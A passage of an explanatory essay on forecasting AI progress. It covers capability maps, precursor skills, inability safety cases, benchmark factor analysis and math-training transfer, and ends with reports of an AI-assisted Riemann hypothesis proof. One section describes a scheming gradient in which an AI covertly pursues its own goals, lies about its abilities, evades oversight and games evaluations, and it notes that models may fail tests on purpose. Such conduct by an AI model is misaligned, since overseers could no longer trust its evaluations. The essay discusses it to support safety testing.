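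These beliefs lead people to draw different arrows. A pessimist who thinks grammar requires symbol-like representations will draw an arrow from those representations to grammar and wait for someone to invent a method that produces them. An optimist may expect existing networks to acquire such representations as they grow, or may doubt that grammar needs them at all. On the optimist's map, many important arrows start from the amount of data and computing power, so the best canary might be how much a model improves as developers make it larger.

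The published map has no such canary, perhaps partly because Cremer asked about the limits of deep learning, and a list of limits naturally looks like a list of missing insights.

Later results favor the optimists on grammar and mathematics. They are weaker evidence that size alone was responsible, because developers also changed their training methods. Continual learning is still a weakness, as a pessimist would have expected. (The interviews can't show which view was more common, since Cremer chose the experts for the variety of their arguments.)

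If experts can't agree on an arrow between two abilities, Cremer and Whittlestone suggest taking a vote. That would produce a single map but hide disagreement that later evidence could help settle. Publishing an optimist's map and a pessimist's side by side would let readers see later which one predicted better.

### Skills that a dangerous act requires

Some AI safety researchers map the abilities that lead to one dangerous capability, a much narrower target than AGI. Pistillo and Stix use the term "precursory capabilities" for the "but for" skills that an act requires, and give the example of a thief who wants to steal the contents of a vault. The thief needs to be a locksmith, which takes skill with tools, good hand-eye coordination and knowledge of how locks work. The thief must first be able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools.

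Pistillo and Stix arrange such skills on a gradient from the most basic to the dangerous capability itself. The idea comes from event trees, diagrams that engineers use to analyze threats to nuclear power plants. Their main example is *scheming*, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. In simplified form, the gradient is:

1. The AI can reason about the fact that others can affect it.
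2. It can reason about how they oversee it, and about its goals being different from theirs.
3. It can work out that it is less likely to achieve its goals if they discover them.
4. It can pursue its goals covertly, and lie about its goals and abilities.
5. It can do this even under strong oversight.
6. It can game evaluations without anyone noticing.

Each stage depends on earlier ones. For instance, an AI can't reason about the need to undermine human oversight unless it can reason about people's ability to affect it.

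Pistillo and Stix want developers to tell government AI safety institutes about each of these skills as soon as they detect it in internal tests, before they release the model. When they wrote in 2024, the public usually learned about a model's dangerous capabilities at its release or later. OpenAI released GPT-4o that May and published its safety assessment in August.

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* also proposes using such skills as triggers in companies' safety policies, so that a developer would have to add safeguards when a model acquired one. Many existing triggers are vague. For example, OpenAI's policy referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons of mass destruction, which reasonable people could interpret differently.

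The paper acknowledges that experts may not agree on a standard list of skills, and that any list could quickly become outdated. An international standard typically takes about three years to develop. The paper suggests that companies start with the parts experts already agree on and leave the formal standard for later.

### What a missing skill shows

A model can't carry out a harmful act if it lacks a skill the act requires. Developers already rely on this reasoning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe. An *inability* case uses test results to argue that the system can't cause the harm. If the system can, developers need the second kind, which has to show that their safeguards would withstand determined attempts to get around them.

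The presence of a required skill is much weaker evidence than its absence. Suppose an attack requires four skills, and a model has a 50% chance of having each one, independently of the others.

| Test results | Chance that the model has all four skills |
|---|---|
| no tests yet | 6% |
| one skill present | 13% |
| two present | 25% |
| three present | 50% |
| any skill absent | 0% |

The attack requires all four skills, so a model that lacks one can't carry it out. Finding that a model has one of the skills only doubles the small probability that it can carry out the attack, and even a model with all four might not be able to combine them.

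One way the inability argument can fail is if the skill isn't necessary. A thief who can't pick a lock could use explosives or bribe someone who knows the combination, so being a locksmith is necessary for picking the lock but not for emptying the vault. Pistillo and Stix also say that a thief who is a locksmith is "more effective" than one who isn't, which describes a helpful skill rather than a necessary one.

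An argument that an AI is unable to cause a particular harm has to cover every route to that harm, including those where a person supplies some of the skills. A criminal who already knows how to break into a computer network may need an AI only to write a convincing email.

The other problem is that a test can miss a skill the model has. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that a model has a certain skill, and it fails a test that never gives a false alarm. If the test misses the skill in 10% of models that have it, the chance falls to about 4%. If it misses the skill in half of them, the chance is still about 18%. Shah and colleagues warn that a malicious user may try much harder to draw out a skill than the developer's testers did.

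A model may also fail on purpose. From the fourth stage of the scheming gradient on, an AI can lie about its abilities, so a poor test result is only weak evidence that it lacks an ability. This is a good reason to test for the earlier stages, since a model that can't reason about oversight at all is very unlikely to be hiding its abilities from its overseers.

Early stages are weak evidence of how close the danger is, because many harmless systems can reason about how people affect them. Skills near the end of the gradient are better signs of danger, but they leave less time to respond.

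How much time precursor skills leave to prepare depends on whether they arrive one by one. Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities won't make large jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. But they don't assume progress will be slow in calendar time. If AI systems greatly accelerated research, a model might pass through several stages within months.

### Steps that don't resemble the goal

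Either kind of map can give early warning only if people can recognize the steps toward a goal before anyone has reached it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that this is often impossible for ambitious goals. They compare the problem to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around your fingers when you try to pull them out. To escape, you have to push your fingers further in, a move you would reject if you measured progress by how far apart your fingers were.

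They tested the idea with simulated robots in a maze. An evolutionary algorithm improved the neural networks that controlled the robots by repeatedly selecting some and changing them slightly. One version favored robots that ended up closer to the exit. The other, called *novelty search*, ignored the exit and favored robots that behaved differently from earlier ones, which in a maze means ending up somewhere new.

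Novelty search needed significantly fewer trials to find a robot that could reach the exit than the algorithm that selected for closeness to the exit. In harder mazes, novelty search nearly always succeeded, while the other algorithm almost always failed. A robot often had to move away from the exit to get around a wall, and selecting for closeness worked against that. Lehman and Stanley got a similar result with simulated two-legged walkers, which walked significantly further when the algorithm selected for novelty.

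Novelty search has been described as "not a panacea". But *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that measuring closeness to a goal becomes less informative as the goal becomes more ambitious. This argument applies to AGI, since few goals are more ambitious.

Cremer and Whittlestone unintentionally give some support to this objection when they cite the theory that a musical protolanguage helped early humans develop grammar. They use the theory to show that one ability can unlock others, but someone watching for the first signs of grammar would probably not have thought to listen for music.

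The other example is stochastic gradient descent, an algorithm for training neural networks that contributed to rapid progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. Nearly all the milestones on the map are abilities rather than training methods like this one. The 34 milestones do not include predicting the next word of a text, although GPT-3 learned most of what it could do that way.

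The objection weakens the inability argument much less, because that argument depends only on which skills a harmful act requires, not on how a model acquired them. A burglar who developed steady hands by playing the violin still needs them to crack a vault. The objection does make such skills less useful as early warnings, since a model might acquire them in an unexpected order or as a side effect of unrelated training.

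Defenders of planning can reply that the robots failed because they had no map. The first algorithm measured only how close each robot came to the exit. If the researchers had rewarded the robots for reaching each corner on the correct route, the same kind of algorithm would probably have succeeded. AI developers are in a better position than the robots because they know what people can do, have some idea of which abilities are involved, and can work separately on one ability, such as memory.

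Novelty search also had an advantage that AI research lacks. A maze has a limited number of places, so a search that keeps trying new ones will eventually find the exit. The number of possible research projects is practically unlimited.

Lehman and Stanley anticipate part of this reply. They note that researchers sometimes train systems on a series of carefully chosen tasks, each building on the last. But choosing those tasks takes detailed knowledge of the problem, and for ambitious goals it may be impossible to identify the steps in advance. The disagreement is therefore about how much people already know about which abilities make others possible.

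When the target is narrow, people may already have most of the knowledge they need to map the abilities it requires. Someone who wants to know whether a model could break into a company's network can list the steps, because human attackers have taken them many times. Cremer and Whittlestone give another example, the use of AI to manipulate voters. They would start by interviewing people who run online political campaigns, who know what still limits their work. One likely answer is that voters stop replying once they realize they are talking to a bot.

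Nobody has built an AGI, and researchers don't agree on its components, so a map of the route to it is mostly guesswork. Cremer and Whittlestone accept that maps become less reliable as the target becomes more abstract, but they prefer an explicit map to the private guesses researchers would otherwise rely on. They also suggest being generous about what counts as a canary, because watching a false one does less harm than missing a real one.

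If the stepping-stone objection is even partly right, forecasters should also watch for progress that no map predicted. One sign would be a new training method that improved many apparently unrelated abilities at once. Forecasters could notice that without knowing in advance which ability would matter.

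## Checking whether abilities rise together across models

Maps of which abilities lead to others depend mostly on expert judgment. But developers and researchers have given hundreds of language models many of the same tests. If the models that are best at coding are nearly always best at translation and science too, all these abilities might come from one general ability. Some researchers look for such an ability in the test results, using methods psychologists developed to study human intelligence.

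### How the method works

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. *Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of the columns, called the first component, that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The second component captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. If the first component captured all the variation, one number per model would be enough to reproduce the table.

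*Factor analysis* is similar but assumes that each score results from a few hidden abilities, called factors, plus something specific to that benchmark. It estimates how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a single factor, *g*, explains why people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores.

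These percentages depend partly on the number of tests. If every pair of k benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share is:

share = [1 + (k − 1) × r] ÷ k

With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.7, the share is 76%. Even if the five benchmarks were completely unrelated, it would be 20%.

### What researchers have found

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting ordinary text). Models trained further to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text. Improving one ability may therefore damage another, which would be hard to explain if a single ability underlay both.

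In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead found one dominant component. The choice of tests may explain much of the difference. Burnell and colleagues included four tests of language modeling, which formed a factor of their own. That factor could not appear in Ruan and colleagues' results because none of their eight benchmarks tested language modeling.

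Most later results also show one dominant factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac found one in 2024, using a public leaderboard. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found only one factor across ten widely used benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed a more varied collection of benchmarks, including video questions, computer use and a factory-building game.

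In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) compiled the largest table, with public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23% of the cells had a score, so they measured the components on smaller groups of models that had all taken the same tests.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17% for three factors |
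| Ruan and colleagues (2024) | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% for the first component |
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 12 | 66% for the general factor |
| Epoch AI (2025) | those with at least 8 scores | those created since 2023 | about 50% for the first component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 | 10 | 75% for the only factor |
| Krakauer (2026) | 19 | 5 | 90% for the first component |
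| Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) | 6 to 42 | 4 to 13 | 78% to 90% for the first component, 91% to 98% for the first two |

Developers often publish a long list of benchmark records with a new model. Google's announcement of Gemini 3, for example, had it leading on nineteen benchmarks. If one factor accounts for most of the variation in scores across models, those results amount to far fewer than nineteen independent pieces of evidence.

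### What is left after the general factor

Epoch AI's second component was only borderline significant, but it had a clear pattern. Models that scored high on it were good at simulated office work and operating computers, and bad at understanding video and very hard mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the bottom five were all OpenAI models, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Four of the top five models on Zeng and Papailiopoulos's second factor are also Claude models, and contest mathematics is at the opposite end of that factor. Both patterns may reflect what Anthropic chose to train for.

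Krakauer argues that models have specialized abilities as well as a general one. After he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between them were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the procedure would produce about this average whether or not the abilities conflict. The first component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so once it is removed, each model's five remainders add up to roughly zero. If some are positive, others must be negative, and with five benchmarks this makes the average correlation about −0.25.

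The pattern among the pairs is more informative. Contest mathematics still went together with graduate-level science, and grade-school arithmetic with coding.

Krakauer also reports that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released since September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. The 64% figure comes from only four models, as Krakauer acknowledges, so it is very weak evidence of a change.

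### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns the idea of a general factor into a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. The formula for a model's expected score is:

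score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Software finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once.

This lets us compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 1. An old model gets 50% on the easy benchmark. A newer model gets 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one, and the newest model gets 88% on the hard one. A rise from 50% to 88% corresponds to 2 units of capability, so the newest model is 4 units above the old one. The formula predicts that the newest model would get 98% on the easy benchmark.

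Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI requires at least four scores for each model. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and has no maximum. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167.

The 17-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret on its own. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured in human working time. If that relationship still held, a 17-point gain would mean the model could complete tasks about ten times as long.

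According to Epoch AI, a rise of ten points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, disputes that any measure of AI capability has equal units, because they all measure something related to capability rather than capability itself. So a steady rise in the index may not mean steady progress in the abilities people care about. No point on the scale marks human level either, so we can't tell from a value of 167 how far a model is from AGI.

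### How unrelated abilities can rise together

Two abilities can rise together because they have the same cause, even if neither helps the other. A strong general factor therefore doesn't show that every ability is a precursor of every other.

Twelve imaginary models differ in *training compute*, the amount of calculation used to train them. More compute improves both coding and translation, but skill at coding does not improve translation.

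| Training compute | Coding and translation scores of four models |
|---|---|
| small | 25 and 25, 25 and 35, 35 and 25, 35 and 35 |
| medium | 45 and 45, 45 and 55, 55 and 45, 55 and 55 |
| large | 65 and 65, 65 and 75, 75 and 65, 75 and 75 |

Across all twelve models, the correlation between coding and translation is 0.91, and the first component captures 96% of the variation. Among models with equal compute, the correlation is exactly zero. Giving one of the medium models extra coding practice would raise its coding score without changing its translation score.

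Real models resemble this example in some ways. Ruan and colleagues found that, within a family of models trained in the same way, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

Burnell and colleagues' results allow a rough check. They report how strongly their three factors correlate with one another and with model size, which is one of the main things that determine training compute. A standard formula, the *partial correlation*, estimates what would remain if all the models were the same size. Applied to their figures, it gives:

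| Pair of abilities | Correlation across all models | Estimate for models of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and reasoning | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Comprehension and language modeling | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Language modeling and reasoning | 0.22 | −0.04 |

With only 29 models, these estimates are very uncertain. They still suggest that much of the connection between the abilities came from size.

Release dates have a similar effect, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Epoch AI warns that models released many years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. When Krakauer removed the time trend from each benchmark, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so progress over time explains only part of the general factor. Training compute could explain some of the rest, since models released in the same month can differ greatly in size.

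Factor analysis can also miss a real precursor. If every model in the table scored zero on storing new memories, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, memory would not correlate with anything, even if acquiring it would make many other abilities possible. To find out whether one ability leads to another, researchers have to change the first and see what happens to the second, as they do in training experiments.

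### Choosing benchmarks and training for them

Researchers can create a strong general factor just by including many similar tests. Suppose nine mathematics benchmarks rank models identically and a tenth, on memory, is unrelated to them. The first component will capture 90% of the variation, even though the tests measure two separate abilities. With five benchmarks of each kind, it would capture only 50%.

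*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its own single factor as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. The ECI has a related weakness. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

Abilities may also rise together because developers work on many of them at once. Epoch AI contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at apparently unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all of that work at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

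An ability that nobody had trained for would improve along with the rest in the deep world. In the contingent world, it would stay missing until someone paid to develop it, so rising scores on other abilities would be no reason to expect it soon.

Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data is also evidence for it, though that data might improve other abilities too. One test would be whether scores on a very unusual task follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model.

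### Strange intelligence

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to put intelligence on one scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. For any formula that rated a system's intelligence at 3.56, another equally plausible formula would give a very different number.

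They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. So one absurd mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions prove that people lack it. An excellent IQ test score doesn't prove that a system has it, either. They also reject the usual sequence from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence, and expect AI to become very capable without ever having a humanlike range of abilities.

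A scale can still be useful even if it is partly arbitrary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that reducing intelligence to one dimension loses a lot of information to the extent that correlations between abilities are weak. These correlations are fairly strong among language models. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks of different types, such as mathematics and coding.

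A general factor also predicts results that were not used to estimate it. Ho and colleagues used their capability numbers to predict models' time horizons, fitting the relationship on about 60% of the models and checking it on the rest. The numbers accounted for 85% of the variation.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the table. Their method, BenchPress, starts from how good the model is overall and how hard the benchmark is, then makes a correction based on two factors. Half of its predictions were within about 4.6 percentage points of the true score. Removing every other benchmark on the same topic made no detectable difference to its accuracy, so BenchPress could predict a mathematics score about as well without any other mathematics scores.

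They also tried it on 27 new models, using only data from models released earlier plus a few of each new model's own scores. With five known scores, the typical error was 4.8 points. (This slightly flatters the method, because the calculation counts the five known scores as perfect predictions.)

That is good evidence against the view that an AI's result on one test gives no information about its other abilities. It is much weaker evidence about systems unlike those in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that BenchPress is unreliable for a model with no close neighbor. It would fail on a chess program such as Stockfish, and they have not tested it on robotics or speech.

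It is also hard to estimate the difficulty of a new kind of test when every model scores near zero on it. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method makes the newest benchmarks look harder than they are. Every model scored near zero on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring of 2026, a few months before GPT-6 Astra solved most of it.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel could also accept all of these predictions. The tables compare language models only with one another, and models built in similar ways may all be strange in the same way. If every model shared a weakness that people don't have, the predictions would still be accurate, and the general factor would not reveal this difference between models and people.

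## Checking whether gains in mathematics carry over to other work

To find out whether improving one ability improves another, researchers train a model further on one subject, keep everything else the same, and test it on other subjects before and after. If a model given further training only in mathematics gets better at coding, the training caused the improvement. This effect is called *transfer*.

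Such experiments can still mislead, because training may teach a model to answer in the form that the grading software accepts. Its score would then rise without any gain in knowledge.

Mathematics is a good subject for these experiments because software can check the answers. AI's most impressive recent progress has also been in mathematics, and Meta's head of AI has argued that, after this progress, few obstacles remain between AI and superintelligence.

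### Imitating solutions or finding them

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a model on mathematics. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to imitate worked solutions, often from a stronger model. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model gets only the problems and writes several solutions to each. Software checks the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of solution that reached the correct answer.

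They first surveyed more than 20 published models that developers had trained to reason. They sorted their tests into mathematics, other reasoning (such as coding, science and planning) and tasks that need little reasoning (such as following instructions). Their *transferability index* compares a model's gains, each measured relative to its score before training:

transferability index = 100 × average gain on other tasks ÷ average gain on mathematics

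A model that improved by 50% at mathematics and 10% at other reasoning would have an index of 20. A negative index means the model improved at mathematics and got worse at the other tasks.

Huan and colleagues conclude that most models that succeed at mathematics fail to transfer their gains to other work, but 14 of the 15 models they list improved on other reasoning tasks. The failures were mostly on tasks that need little reasoning, where all nine models trained with supervised fine-tuning got worse and five of the six trained with reinforcement learning improved.

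Those models also differed in size and training data, so Huan and colleagues trained a single model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in both ways on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, a larger model supplied the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with the right answer. The SFT column below shows results for the version that did better at mathematics.

| Test | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
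|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Medical exams | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Recognizing made-up facts | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

Both methods greatly improved the model's mathematics, but SFT damaged several other abilities. This may be because SFT trains the model to write like another model, while RL builds on solutions the model already produces. For example, when asked to write a resignation email, the SFT model filled its response with words such as "wait" and "maybe", as if it were working on a hard problem. The RL model's wording stayed much closer to the original model's.

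The RL model's index of about 80 for other reasoning, which would suggest that most of the gain carried over, depends heavily on the planning test. The untrained model scored only 10.7% on that test in Huan and colleagues' study, but 54.3% in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026). After similar training, it scored about the same in both studies, 65.4% and 66.1%.

Since the two teams agree about the trained model, they probably tested the untrained one differently. Many of the untrained model's answers may have been correct but not in the expected form. With 54.3% as the starting score, the index would fall from about 80 to about 14, which is still positive transfer.

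### Repeating the experiment on another model

Cheng and colleagues also used RL to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model, on the same mathematics problems as Qwen. The table shows the percentage-point change in each model's score.

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (MATH500) | +11.9 | +2.0 |
| Programming | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| Graduate-level science | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| Planning | +11.8 | −4.3 |
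| Common sense about time | +13.5 | −8.4 |
| Using software tools | −8.2 | +9.3 |
| Following instructions | −6.6 | −1.2 |
| Recognizing made-up facts | −6.7 | −1.0 |

Gemma hardly improved at mathematics, so it had few gains to carry over, and its results are weaker evidence than Qwen's. Qwen improved a lot at mathematics but got worse at using tools and following instructions.

SFT did worse overall, but the SFT version of Qwen beat the RL version at graduate-level science, 56% to 47%, and solved almost twice as many problems from a 2024 mathematics contest. The SFT version also scored zero on two tests. Guessing alone should have earned some points, so the model had probably stopped answering in a form the grader could read.

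To explain the uneven results, Cheng and colleagues divide solving a problem into choosing a strategy and carrying it out. In their mathematical model, RL favors the strategies that work on the most training problems similar to the new one. With long enough training, only those strategies would remain, in their original proportions to one another.

Suppose a model faces a new problem that has nothing to do with mathematics, and its training favored strategies B and C equally but not A:

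| Strategy | Chance of trying it before training | Chance after training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 60% |
| C | 20% | 40% |

If only B solves the new problem, training has doubled the model's chance of choosing the right strategy. If only A does, training has made the problem impossible for it. (Real training stops earlier, and real models don't choose from a fixed list.)

The researchers found some signs of this in Qwen. They collected 16 solutions to each of 240 questions before and after training, and the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy missing from the untrained model's 16. That doesn't prove the strategy was new, because the untrained model might have used it if given more attempts.

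A better way to look for new abilities is to allow many more attempts. On a puzzle called BoxNet, the model solved 34% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts before mathematics training and 51% after it. On the 2024 contest problems, the figure fell from 90% to 83%, a difference of only two problems out of 30. So training on mathematics can help a model solve some problems in another subject that it previously failed in all 1,024 attempts, but it doesn't do so reliably.

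### Mathematics gains more than it gives

Other experiments suggest that gains carry over to mathematics from other subjects more readily than from mathematics to other subjects. *When Domains Interact* (2026) used RL to train a small model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. The model improved at mathematics whichever subject it was trained on. It improved at logic and puzzles mainly when trained on them directly, though training on mathematics raised its logic score from about 2% to 6% and its puzzle score from 21% to 30%.

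*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports a larger effect. After SFT and RL on puzzles, with no mathematics, a model solved 36% of a set of very hard mathematics problems within 32 attempts each, up from 16%. The model would, however, have seen plenty of mathematics in its original training.

Some of the transfer is clearly more than a change in format. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), models learned to find counterexamples to mathematical claims, with software checking each one. On grade-school word problems, which the original model already answered in the right form, RL raised the score from 83% to 88%, while SFT alone left it at about 82%. But this was transfer from one kind of mathematics to another. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that RL on mathematics preserved a model's other skills better than SFT did, but improved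 them only a little.

Mathematical skill therefore looks like a modest precursor of other abilities, at least in models of the size tested. It may be more a sign of good training in general than a cause of those abilities. Both controlled comparisons used models with 12 to 14 billion parameters and at most 200 training steps. Gains in mathematics may carry over more in the largest models, but people outside the companies that build those models can't run the same experiment on them.

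### From contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis

The largest models have meanwhile become extraordinarily good at mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's hardest set of research-level problems with known answers. The best score was about 5% when it launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. (Epoch AI had corrected the set in between, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.)

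AI systems have also begun to answer questions that nobody had answered before. OpenAI announced in September that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes this as a "forced" version, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The company released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports that they contain hundreds of solutions to unsolved problems, which could take some time to confirm.

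On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeta function, a formula closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is ½.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of an argument. The next day, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified it. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

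1. The library already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined carefully.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several independent programs checked the proof itself. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

Scientific American has reported that independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid, according to The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*. James Maynard, a leading number theorist at Oxford, said he was 98% or 99% confident.

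Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that it passed independent checks by mathematicians at Waterloo and MIT. It also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes a similar claim about a larger family of functions. (Alpöge's remark that a written proof would fill more than 250,000 pages was a joke, although several outlets reported it as fact.)

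As of early December, software had verified the proof several times. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports no documented fatal error, but also no complete independent human review of the long written versions. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, hasn't decided whether to pay. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. The institute's president said that these rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

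Alpöge says that he steered the project toward a promising approach and that Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The result shows what a very strong mathematician and a very strong model could do together in about six weeks, but we can't tell from it how far the model would have got without him.

It also came much earlier than people expected. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* mentions forecasters who expected the hypothesis to remain unresolved until 2035. A month before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might prove it by 2050. This is good evidence that people had underestimated AI in mathematics. Whether they have made the same mistake about other fields depends on how much those fields resemble mathematics.

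### Wang's argument that intelligence is no longer the gap

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks the proof says a great deal about other fields. He published his argument on X two days after Alpöge's announcement. Put together from several reports, it goes like this:

1. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model began to solve the hardest problems in the AIME, a contest for high school students. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, reports Wang's view that these problems demand far more intellectual ability than most people's everyday work.
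2. AI still couldn't do most of that work, so it must have lacked something other than intelligence, namely specialized knowledge, context and practical execution.
3. Developers spent two years supplying these, and AI became very good at coding, cybersecurity and acting as an agent.
4. The Riemann hypothesis may be the most demanding problem people have ever devised, and AI has now helped to solve it.
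5. Intelligence is therefore no longer what keeps AI from greatly surpassing people in every field.

TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Alexandr Wang as saying that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation". By plumbing he seems to mean the technical setup that connects a model to the data and tools a job requires. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) adds that he expects AI to automate AI research because he considers it much less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis.

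Wang is right that difficult reasoning wasn't the only obstacle in 2024. A model that could solve contest problems but couldn't fix an ordinary bug in a large program lacked something that mathematics doesn't test. The fast progress in coding since then also fits his account.

But the argument ranks problems by how hard people find them, which was already misleading for chess. If proofs are easier for a machine than for people, and running a clinic is harder, then producing a proof that people find extremely hard doesn't show that the machine can do everything people find easier.

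Wang treats know-how and experimentation as separate from intelligence. But people learn know-how mostly by doing a job, and an AI that could pick it up as quickly as a new employee would have the continual learning that many researchers consider the main missing ability. Experimentation includes deciding which experiment is worth six months of work and working out what an ambiguous result means. Someone could therefore accept his whole list of gaps and still conclude that AI lacks an essential part of intelligence.

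The transfer experiments are a further reason for caution. If mathematics training improved a general intelligence that other tasks then drew on, we would expect gains on nearly all of them. Qwen instead got better at planning and worse at using tools. Wang could reply that the best models are far larger than Qwen, or that tool use depends on interface details rather than general intelligence.

His history could also be explained by how easily AI's work can be checked. AI has advanced most in mathematics and coding, where software can check at least part of its work. Progress since 2024 would look much the same whether intelligence had stopped being the bottleneck or AI had improved fastest where checking is easy. The two explanations lead us to expect different progress in fields where checking is slow or uncertain.

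### What a reliable check is worth

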